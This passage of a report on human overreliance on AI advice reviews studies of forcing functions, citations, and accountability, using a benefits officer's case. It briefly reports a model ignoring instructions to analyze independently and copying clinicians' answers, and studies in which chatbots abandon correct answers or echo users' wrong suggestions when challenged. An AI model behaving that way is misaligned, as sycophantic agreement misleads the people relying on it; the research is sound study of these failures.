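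Advice can't distort a judgment that someone records before seeing it, but the evidence that this improves the final decision is less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial of a customized GPT-4 described earlier, clinicians' overall scores did not clearly differ between those who made their own assessment first and those who saw the model's first. However, those who saw the model's assessment first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

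The model in that trial was usually right, and the researchers planted no errors. Anchoring on good advice improves decisions, so a method that weakens anchoring can make them worse. Judging first is most useful when the advice may be badly wrong.

Judging first added little time. Clinicians who did so averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others. The difference was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions.

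The trial also showed that letting the model see a clinician's answers can spoil the method. Clinicians who judged the case first then pasted their answers into the chat along with it. The model was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but it apparently didn't. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where the model had not seen a clinician's answers. The analysis was exploratory and the sample small, but the difference is large.

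If the assistant copies the officer, their agreement is not evidence that either is right. The officer should therefore keep the provisional decision on paper or in a separate file, and give the assistant only the facts of the case.

Some tools make suggestions before users have had time to form a first judgment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested one that did this while doctors were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses, and reported a signal of overreliance.

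### Delays and prompts to think

Deciding first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts people to make them think before accepting an answer. Other such functions make people wait before they see the advice, or ask them a question about it. Medicine and aviation used cognitive forcing functions, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", long before chatbots.

In the best-known test with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it with a similar one lower in carbohydrate. Forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. But participants liked the more effective designs less, and most of the benefit went to those who enjoy effortful thinking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the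 forcing functions also made people less likely to follow correct advice.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The review *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse. It also mentions "alert fatigue", in which physicians stop responding to warnings when they see too many.

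The wording of the prompt may matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing a set of product reviews. Three of the five contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth saw no prompt.

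People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. The paper's abstract overstates this result by saying that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance". After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the drafts correctly than the group with no prompt.

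Participants' opinions were also a poor guide to what helped. They rated the combination of both prompts most helpful, but Ghosh and colleagues found no significant evidence that it improved people's judgments.

These disappointing results make sense if the main problem is missing evidence. An officer who must look at the assistant's paragraph for 30 seconds will not discover a medical exception that the paragraph omits. Payment and feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but people there could check the answers with simple arithmetic. A pause is more likely to help when the person can use it to check the answer.

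*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats people as weighing the effort of thinking against its benefits, and forcing functions as a way to change that effort. Designers can also make checking easier. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link that opens the regulation at the right paragraph may therefore help the officer more than a compulsory wait.

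If an office does use a prompt, the prompt should be specific to the decision, such as "What does this answer assume about why the applicant was away?" An officer who can't answer that knows what to ask next. A general prompt like "Have you considered this carefully?" makes it easy to just click "yes". Specific prompts are a reasonable design, but they are unproven.

### Asking for several answers

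A language model can give different answers to the same question, so comparing two or three should reveal when its answer is unstable. The points on which they differ show what to check.

In one experiment, researchers asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person read one, two or three AI-written passages, some of which gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, while others gave Germany. People who read conflicting passages thought less of the AI's ability. When two passages conflicted, people also understood the material better, as measured by three questions. With three passages, conflict had no clear effect on understanding.

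In the same experiment, 54 of 57 people switched to the AI's answer when every passage opposed their first answer. When only two of three passages opposed it, 38 of 54 switched, so seeing the passages conflict made people more willing to keep their own view.

However, the method did not make people better at knowing when to keep their first answer. When two of the three passages were correct, 71% of the 38 people who had started with the wrong answer switched to the correct one. When two were wrong, 69% of the 16 people who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. These groups were small, but the results give no sign that people could tell whether the majority was correct. Some participants said they had chosen the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, which is the habit the method is supposed to interrupt.

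The extra answers take only seconds to produce, so most of the added time goes into reading them. Two answers seem to be enough to reveal a conflict, and a third may encourage people to go with the majority. The officer should request the answers in separate chats, so that the first doesn't influence the second, and should read the regulation if they conflict.

Agreement between the answers is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Asking a second company's model helps somewhat, but that model may have been trained on the same incomplete pages.

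### Showing sources, contradictions and uncertainty

An interface can add information about the answer it gives instead of adding more answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested two common additions, explanations and links to sources. They gave 308 people in the United States difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each person saw some answers alone, some with an explanation, some with three links, and some with both.

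The first two columns of figures below show how often people agreed with Theta. The last two, calculated from the first two, show how often people would be right if half of the answers were wrong, as in the experiment, or if only 5% were.

| What people saw with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People right, if 50% of answers are wrong | People right, if 5% are wrong |
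|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as a remedy for overreliance should. Without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

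The best display depends on how often the system errs. When half of the answers were wrong, sources alone did best. If only 5% were wrong and people behaved the same way, sources with an explanation would do best, because the extra trust would usually be justified. But an office that cares mainly about its worst mistakes might still leave out the explanation, since people accepted more wrong answers when they saw one.

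Links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, but that was higher than the 24.2% for people who saw links but didn't open them and the 19.5% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, but links elsewhere may not support the answer. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust. Showing sources therefore helps reliably only if someone opens them and checks that they support the answer. The next section covers this checking.

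Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. One response included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it listed about 213 million people for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions occurred naturally in the responses to only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

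Checking an explanation for contradictions takes almost no effort and needs no outside source. The officer can ask whether the facts in the paragraph lead to its conclusion. But an answer can be consistent and still leave something out. For example, "The limit is 90 days, the applicant was away for 150, so the entitlement has ended" contains no contradiction.

Expressing uncertainty has had mixed results. Kim and colleagues summarize experiments in which doubtful parts of a response were highlighted or phrases such as "I'm not sure" were added. They report that some of these cues helped people rely on AI appropriately and others didn't. Signals of reliability did help physicians in the 2026 trial described earlier. But hedges are useful only if they single out the answers most likely to be wrong.

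Suppose the assistant hedges on 20 of 100 answers, and those 20 include four of its five errors. The officer could check those 20 and accept the other 80, only about 1% of which would be wrong. The most useful hedges also name the missing fact. If the assistant writes "this depends on why the applicant was abroad", the officer can phone and ask, whereas "benefit rules can be complex" doesn't tell the officer what to check.

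### An assistant that asks questions instead of answering

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tried a more ambitious remedy. They built an assistant that asked users how they planned to find and judge the evidence instead of answering their questions. It taught methods that professional fact-checkers use, such as leaving a page to see what others have written about it.

The researchers randomly assigned 261 people to one of three search pages. Each person had to answer one medical question: whether antioxidants help with female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps with low back pain. Systematic reviews support a yes only for melatonin. The first page, with 88 people, showed ten ordinary links. The second, with 81, added an AI overview, which gave a deliberately wrong answer when people searched for their medical question. The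 third, with 92, had the wrong overview and the questioning assistant.

| | Links only | Wrong AI overview | Wrong overview and questioning assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Results opened, among people who opened any | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
| Searches per person | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

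The wrong overview clearly reduced accuracy, and the assistant did not significantly improve it. People with the assistant were right 9 percentage points more often than those with the overview alone, but groups of this size could easily differ that much by chance. They were also right almost 14 points less often than people with only links. That difference (p = 0.043) missed the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses. This result does not support Bink and colleagues' statement that the assistant's group "matched baseline levels", because missing the threshold is not evidence that the two groups were equally accurate.

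The assistant did not lead to more searching either. The planned tests found no significant difference in the number of searches or results opened. However, the average for results opened seems to include only people who opened at least one, since those 166 people opened 311 in total, or 1.87 each. Averaged over everyone, people opened about 1.7 results with links only, 1.2 with the overview and 0.7 with the assistant. An exploratory test confirmed that the share of people who opened any results differed between the groups.

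All but three of the 92 people wrote to the assistant, and they exchanged about five messages each way over three minutes on average. Almost all conversations began before the person had searched for anything. The conversations probably used up time and effort that people would otherwise have spent reading results. The researchers had told participants to expect a seven-minute study and paid them £1.

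Some participants appreciated the questions. One said, "It made me think rather than just searching without thinking." Others found them tedious, and one told the assistant, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". That complaint is valid, because asking people how they would judge a source helps only if they have some idea, and those without one need an example or a place to start.

Participants who opened at least one result answered correctly in 62% of cases, compared with 40% for those who opened none. Opening results may not have caused this difference, because people weren't randomly assigned to open them. Those who did may have been more careful or more interested. The links-only group also opened results most often and never saw the wrong overview, which could explain much of the gap even if opening a page had no effect.

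The search results were biased too, with about twice as many of the short summaries on the results page answering "yes" to the medical question as "no". When the first result people clicked had a summary with a clear answer, that answer was "yes" 97% of the time. Participants were right 89.4% of the time about melatonin, where the answer is yes, but only 41.7% of the time about antioxidants and 32.6% about traction. Someone checking a claim that a treatment works should therefore look for evidence that it doesn't.

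The trial covered one session, three health questions and one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The assistant couldn't see what people searched for or which results they found, and it asked about research methods rather than the facts of a case. An assistant could ask the benefits officer "Why was the applicant abroad?" in seconds, and the question might prevent the error. Such a question could still work even though Bink and colleagues' assistant failed, but that failure suggests asking few questions and leaving time to act on the answers.

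### Matching the method to the situation

No method here works everywhere, and a person who can't judge the matter needs different help from one who can. Writing down a first judgment helps an experienced officer, but someone who has never read the regulation can only guess. Conflicting answers or a specific hedge can still alert the inexperienced officer that something is wrong, though another person may have to find out what. The table is a judgment based on the evidence above. Nobody has tested these combinations, so an office should try them on its own cases before relying on them.

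| Stakes | Time available | Can the user judge the matter? | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Yes or no | Accept the answer unless it contradicts itself or names a missing fact |
| High | Minutes | Yes | Write down a decision and a reason before reading the AI answer; if the two disagree, open the primary source |
| High | Hours or days | Yes | Decide from the full file first, get an AI answer without revealing that decision, and check every point of disagreement against the evidence |
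| High | Minutes | No | Ask for a second answer in a separate chat; if the answers conflict, or the decision is hard to reverse, postpone it |
| High | Hours or days | No | Pass the case to someone who can judge it, and withhold the AI answer until that person has recorded a view |
| High, with a term open to several readings | Hours or days | Yes, but reasonable people disagree | Look for a definition or ruling; if there is none, set out the readings side by side and ask whoever has authority over the rule to choose |

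## Justifying the decision with evidence one has checked

Once the officer has reached a decision, the applicant may ask for the reasons. An AI answer can seem to supply them, but how much it supplies depends on what stands behind it. Consider three versions of the same statement from the assistant:

- "According to the official rules, entitlement ends after 90 days abroad." This sounds supported, but gives the officer nothing to open.
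- The same sentence, with a link to an agency page about foreign travel that never mentions a 90-day limit. The link works and the page is on the right subject, but it doesn't support the claim.
- The same sentence, with a link to the paragraph of the regulation that sets the limit. Here the source does support the claim.

Even a sentence that its source supports may not justify the decision. The paragraph shows that a 90-day limit exists, but refusing this applicant also requires that no exception applies. The agency's incomplete leaflet would support the sentence just as well.

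### How often answers show sources and users question them

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, compared how often chatbots sound as if they have sources with how often they show them. They analyzed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the answer contained something checkable and the user's reply engaged with it.

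In those qualifying pairs, 31.9% of the answers invoked an outside authority with phrases such as "research suggests", but only 1.33% included a web address. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

The true gap is probably smaller. Software found the authority phrases by matching word patterns, and when a person reviewed about 20 of the matches, only about two thirds were correct. Adjusting for this brings the ratio down to about 16 to 1. The saved conversations also leave out some of what users saw. For example, the ChatGPT and Gemini records have no field for sources displayed outside the answer's text.

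In 28.7% of the qualifying pairs, users questioned the answer by asking for evidence or confirmation, or by disputing it. This questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five qualifying pairs, users in the most skeptical tenth questioned at least about 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted writing help, perhaps because an error is obvious when code fails to run.

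The transcripts can't show how much real checking took place. A user who opened a source or phoned an expert and then carried on with the chat counts as accepting the answer. Someone who read the answer and left isn't in the data, because there was no next message. But asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though it only sends the question back to the same system. The transcripts also don't show whether a user who disputed an answer was right.

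A language model labeled the replies. One human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed. The 28.7% is therefore good evidence that people often question chatbots, but not that they end up with their own reasons.

### Whether the linked source supports the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. They then tested whether the links worked, whether the pages were on the right topic, and whether they supported the specific claims. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Every link from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked and 94% were relevant, yet fewer than half supported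 the claim.

More searching made the answers less well supported. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many pages. A long list of sources is therefore not evidence that an answer is better supported.

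These figures may make the citations look worse than they were. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been intended to support. A language model also judged whether the citations supported the sentences, and it counted uncertain cases as failures.

Other tests have produced higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The tasks and scoring differ too much for the benefits officer to use any of these numbers to predict how reliable the assistant's links will be.

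An unsupported answer can still be right. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI overviews on 4,326 searches, and Search Engine Land reports that accuracy rose from 85% in October to 91% in February, after Google upgraded the underlying model. Over the same period, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links rose from 37% to 56%. The overviews became more accurate but harder to confirm from their own links. Combining these figures, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

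The Miami Herald describes an overview of the Bob Marley Museum's opening. One of the overview's links led to a travel blog that was inexact about the opening, and another to a Wikipedia page that gave the year as both 1986 and 1987.

Some claims have no visible source. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with records of the web pages the systems retrieved. They split answers into single claims and used language models to look for support for each claim in those pages. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of the models' judgments in a sample.

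Between 30% and 46% of claims were supported by the citation directly after them. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% had support only in pages that the system had retrieved but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page. ChatGPT's unsupported claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for its claims supported by the citation directly after them.

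A reader can't tell from the answer whether an uncited claim came from a good page or from no page. Checking whether the links work won't reveal much, since only 1% to 2% of the cited addresses were invented. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) propose in *The Rise of AI Search* that every important claim should link to the specific passage that supports it. Until systems do this reliably, the officer has to find the passage. It makes sense to start with the claim that would change the decision if it were false.

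### Links raise trust even when nobody opens them

Better displays might encourage people to open sources. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 people question a chatbot about a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and then write a short essay. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five chatbot designs. One showed no sources. The other four showed sources in an expandable list, in cards that appeared when the pointer passed over a citation, in a list below the answer, or in a sidebar.

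When source details were always visible, below the answer or in the sidebar, people moved the pointer over them about 24 to 27 times each, compared with four or five times in the other two designs. But they rarely clicked in any design, averaging from 0.32 clicks per person with the pop-up cards to 0.85 with the expandable list, over a conversation meant to include at least four questions. The pointer counts may overstate people's interest, because people can easily cross a large card by accident.

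The sidebar also increased people's agreement with the claim they were researching, and the number of sources did not clearly change this effect. He and Liu tested many outcomes, so this could be a chance result, but it is a reason not to assume that displaying sources prominently makes people more critical.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 US adults saw AI answers to questions about public issues such as gun control and vaccines. Adding links made people trust the answers more, and broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. But people who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none, so the links also encouraged some inspection.

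In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Some answers came with relevant citations, and others with random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, although random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Participants may have noticed that some addresses had nothing to do with the question.

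Participants in that study checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and even hovering over a citation number to see the address counted as a check. They had less trust in the answers they checked than in the ones they didn't. The study can't show whether they checked because they already doubted an answer or began to doubt it after checking.

### Why the assistant can't confirm its own answer

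An officer who is short of time might ask the assistant to explain its answer and paste the explanation into the file. But the explanation comes from the same model, using the same information. If that information lacks the medical exception, the model can produce a long explanation of the 90-day limit that omits the exception.

Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, point out that a model's explanation may not reflect the process that produced its answer. It is therefore poor evidence of how the model reached its conclusion, but it may still contain an argument that a person can test. For example, an officer can easily confirm from the passport that "The applicant was away for 150 days, which is more than 90." The officer can then justify the decision with the passport and the arithmetic, having used the explanation only to find what to check.

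Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" doesn't add evidence either, and it can make the answer worse. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which this question made chatbots abandon between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

Challenging a model's answer can also help. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small models on their answers to multiple-choice questions. When one of them, Qwen3-4B, was allowed a long reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 66% to about 72%. When it was allowed only a short reply, it corrected far fewer errors and its accuracy did not improve.

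Lee gives a formula for the overall effect. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak.

The challenge helps only if a is below c / (c + k), which is about 76% for Qwen3-4B on these questions. Suppose the officer's assistant is right 95% of the time and reacts to the challenge as Qwen3-4B did. Of 100 answers, the challenge would correct about two of the five wrong ones and make the assistant abandon about 13 of the 95 right ones. On an easier set of science questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, which raised the break-even point to about 93%. Larger models may behave differently, but a challenge puts more right answers at risk when the assistant is more accurate.

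Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found even less benefit on trivia questions with short answers. Of 81 wrong answers that a model had given twice, asking the question again fixed two, and starting a new chat fixed none. Giving the model the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. In a related test, a retrieved sentence fixed 67% to 76% of such errors when it contained the answer, and at most 16% when it didn't.

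Lee's questions listed the right answer among the options, so a model could reach it by reasoning, while Tran's models had to recall a fact. That probably explains part of the difference. A missing exception is more like a missing fact, because reasoning about the numbers 90 and 150 won't reveal it.

Tran also found that assistants often replaced right answers with plausible wrong ones suggested by the user. If the officer asks "Doesn't hospital treatment count?" and the assistant agrees, it may only be repeating the officer's suggestion, so the officer still has to find the exception in the regulation.

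### Verifying, presenting and taking responsibility

Stoyanov and Ilieva's framework sets out when a researcher may present a claim that AI helped to produce. It separates three things that are easy to run together: whether a person has completed the checks that the claim needs, whether someone presents the claim as justified, and who takes responsibility for presenting it. For a claim g, they write the condition as

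P(g) = 1 ⟹ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅.

P(g) = 1 means someone presents the claim as justified, and V(g) = 1 means the checks are complete. R(g) is the set of people who take responsibility, which can't be empty or include an AI system. The condition is the same whether a person or a model did most of the work, so a human author who hasn't read the cited sources also fails it.

A claim can still be false after all the checks are done. Stoyanov and Ilieva illustrate this with three AI-generated claims that a person has fully checked. This report adds the examples from the benefits case.

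| What the checks show | What the person may do | Example from the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports the claim | Present it, or decide not to | "The regulation has an exception for people who go abroad for medical treatment." |
| The evidence doesn't support the claim | Drop or revise it, and check any revised version separately | "The entitlement ended because the absence was longer than 90 days." |
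| The evidence is negative, mixed or qualified | Report the result, with its uncertainty and limits | "The applicant went abroad for treatment," when the hospital letter doesn't give the reason for the journey |

It is easy to forget to check a revised claim. After finding the exception, the officer might feel that the case is solved and approve the payments without checking whether the exception covers this applicant. That it does is a new claim, which the regulation alone can't support.

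For Stoyanov and Ilieva, taking responsibility for a claim means understanding the essential evidence and reasoning behind it, and being ready to explain, defend or reconsider it. It doesn't require repeating every technical step. An officer can rely on a hospital's diagnosis without examining the patient, but has to know why the diagnosis matters to the decision.

The framework is conceptual, and its main weakness is that it treats verification as either complete or incomplete. A hurried look and a careful reading could both count as complete unless someone has defined what checking the claim requires. Stoyanov and Ilieva leave measures of quality to later work. An agency could reduce the problem by listing the required checks in advance.

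### A record for the file

Stoyanov and Ilieva recommend keeping an "epistemic record" during the work, covering what the AI contributed, what people checked, how they reached the decision and who took responsibility. The more a decision depends on the AI's contribution, the more detail the record needs. A benefits office could use a shorter version with five entries.

Suppose the applicant's first hospital letter left the reason for the journey unclear, so the officer asked for a fuller one. After reading it, the officer might write this record:

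| Entry | What the officer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The entitlement continues, because the applicant went abroad for medical treatment. |
| Source opened | The regulation's full section on absences, in the version in force on the travel dates; both hospital letters; the passport stamps. |
| Passage relied on | The exception below the 90-day limit, for people who go abroad "for medical treatment". The second letter says that the hospital booked the operation three weeks before the applicant left, and that treatment and recovery took 138 days. |
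| Alternative rejected and why | The entitlement ended after 90 days: the leaflet and the AI assistant both gave this rule, but both left out the exception. The applicant traveled for another reason and saw a doctor while away: the booking date makes this unlikely. |
| Remaining doubt | The letter doesn't account for the last 12 days abroad. Nobody has phoned the hospital to confirm the booking date, and a date after departure would reopen the case. |

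In a real file, the officer would add the paragraph number and quote the passage exactly, so that a colleague could find it quickly. They would also note which assistant they had used and what they had asked it. The assistant's answer appears in the record as a view the officer considered and rejected, not as a source.

Someone who still has doubts about the decision should name the fact that could change it, as an assistant should when it hedges. Here, that fact is the booking date.

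If the officer had pasted the assistant's paragraph into a refusal, the same form would have exposed the problem, because the officer could have entered the claim "entitlement ended after 90 days" but not a source, a copied passage or a rejected alternative.

The record can also fail, because an assistant could fill in all five entries in seconds, and they might look more careful than an honest officer's notes. The officer should therefore copy the passage from the opened document, not from the AI answer, and a supervisor should occasionally check the copied passage against the document. Writing the record also takes time, so an office should require it only when the stakes justify the effort.

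### Striking out the AI answer

Before signing, the officer can cross out every reason that rests only on the AI answer and check whether the remaining reasons still support the decision. In the record above, the regulation, the letters and the passport stamps still support it, whereas the pasted refusal has no reasons left.

A decision can pass the test even if the officer used AI to find the evidence. If the assistant had pointed the officer to the exception, and the officer had then read it in the regulation, the officer could cross out the assistant's answer without losing the reason. But if the hospital letter were in a language the officer can't read and the assistant had translated it, crossing out the translation would remove the booking date, and the decision would no longer be justified. The officer could ask a human translator to check the sentence containing the date, or record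 that the decision depends on a machine translation.

A bad decision can also pass this test if the officer looks only for support. Suppose the officer accepts the assistant's refusal, opens the regulation to find a reason for it, copies out the 90-day limit and stops reading. The limit is real, so it still supports the refusal after the officer crosses out the AI answer. To catch this mistake, the officer also has to test the rejected alternative by asking what evidence, apart from the assistant's answer, shows that no exception applies. An officer who stopped reading at the limit has no such evidence and needs to read the next few lines of the regulation.

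## Who is responsible for the decision

Suppose the benefits officer had signed the refusal without doing any of the checks, and the applicant, who had been in hospital abroad, had lost three months' income. Asking who is responsible can mean asking who caused the loss, who has to explain it, or who has to pay for it, and the answers may differ.

Many people helped cause the loss, including the officer, the manager who bought the assistant and whoever left the medical exception out of the leaflet. Answerability is the duty to explain and defend a decision to those it affects and to accept the consequences. It falls mainly on the officer and the agency, because they made the decision. Liability means the law can make someone pay compensation or face a penalty. In many countries the agency would be liable here, and the officer would not pay personally.

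*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned an airline chatbot that had wrongly told a grieving passenger he could claim a reduced fare after traveling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held the airline liable for the error, and ordered it to pay about C$800.

People can also be answerable when they did nothing wrong, as Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). On this view, a person is answerable if they caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. The standard example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful truck driver who hits a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to say the death had nothing to do with him. The parents can ask what happened, and he owes them a reply, even if he can say only that he took every precaution.

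Kiener reasons that when people fail to achieve what a duty aims at, it becomes a duty to do the next best thing, which for the driver includes explaining himself. Other philosophers hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, which would exclude the driver. The disagreement hardly matters for an officer who signed without looking, since that was a judgment, but it does matter for a careful officer who refused a claim because the hospital letter got lost in the mail. On Kiener's view, the careful officer still owes the applicant an explanation, though not a confession of fault.

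### What a person can hand over

Many people hold that a task can be delegated to an AI system but responsibility for it cannot. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that AI lacks the freedom and awareness that responsibility requires, so responsibility stays with the people who develop and use it. His main argument is that people affected by a decision may demand reasons for it, so someone must be able to give reasons that make sense to them, and an engineer's understanding of the software is not enough.

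The applicant needs someone who can listen to an objection, reconsider the decision and bear the consequences if it is wrong. A chatbot can produce a reply to the objection, but it can't be dismissed or pay compensation. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of machine minds.

Routine medicine seems to be a counterexample, but a doctor who relies on a test result leaves the job of answering for that result to people who can do it. A doctor who sees a dangerously high potassium result treats the patient without repeating the test, and may know little about how the laboratory's analyzer works. But the doctor can explain why they ordered the test, what the result means for this patient and why the treatment follows. If the patient doubts the number, the laboratory staff can answer for it, because they run samples with known values, keep the results and can repeat the test.

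A senior officer who signs a trainee's draft has not read everything the trainee read, but the trainee can say which paragraph of the regulation they relied on. The senior officer is still responsible for how closely they supervised the work and for trusting this trainee with this case.

People can delegate answerability, and they often divide it. This works when each part ends up with a person or organization that can answer for it. Hardwig set a similar condition for trust, that the chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence.

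The assistant's paragraph does not meet this condition. A colleague who states that the entitlement has ended is committed to that claim, and the officer can ask them to justify it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that nobody holds this commitment when a chatbot makes the statement, and that treating the chatbot as a proxy does not solve the problem. The Air Canada ruling suggests that the law can at least hold a company responsible for what its own chatbot says. The ruling helps less when an officer relies on a general assistant whose maker has never seen the regulation.

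An agency could take over some of the laboratory's role by testing the assistant on cases with known answers, repeating the tests after every update and naming someone who answers for the results. An officer could then defend relying on the assistant to count days between passport stamps, but not relying on it for the refusal. A potassium level is one piece of evidence, and the doctor decides what to do about it, whereas the assistant's paragraph already contains the decision.

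### When nobody seems responsible, or the wrong person does

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody responsible. People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A manufacturer hands control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither can predict its behavior.

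One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Such systems learn by trial and error, so errors are part of how they work and not a sign of bad programming. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give these machines up, so society would face cases that its traditional ideas of responsibility could not cover.

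Kiener replies that there is an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. If a self-driving truck hits someone, the software engineers, the testers, the officials who set the standards, the designers of the alerts and the person using the truck may all have contributed to a harm they were supposed to guard against. The practical difficulty is then dealing with so many answerable people. Coeckelbergh adds that some will have an interest in misdescribing their part, and that responsibility need not be shared equally. Kiener's reply works for answerability, but it doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame, which depends more on the control Matthias wrote about.

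The benefits officer has that control. They can't predict what the assistant will write, but they can read it before acting, open the regulation and decline to sign. Matthias considered having a human expert verify a machine's lung cancer diagnoses, but dismissed the idea in a footnote because the machine was meant for places that had no expert. His argument is therefore strongest where nobody can check the output in time, and weak where checking takes ten minutes.

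Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described the opposite danger, in which people find someone to blame but pick the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

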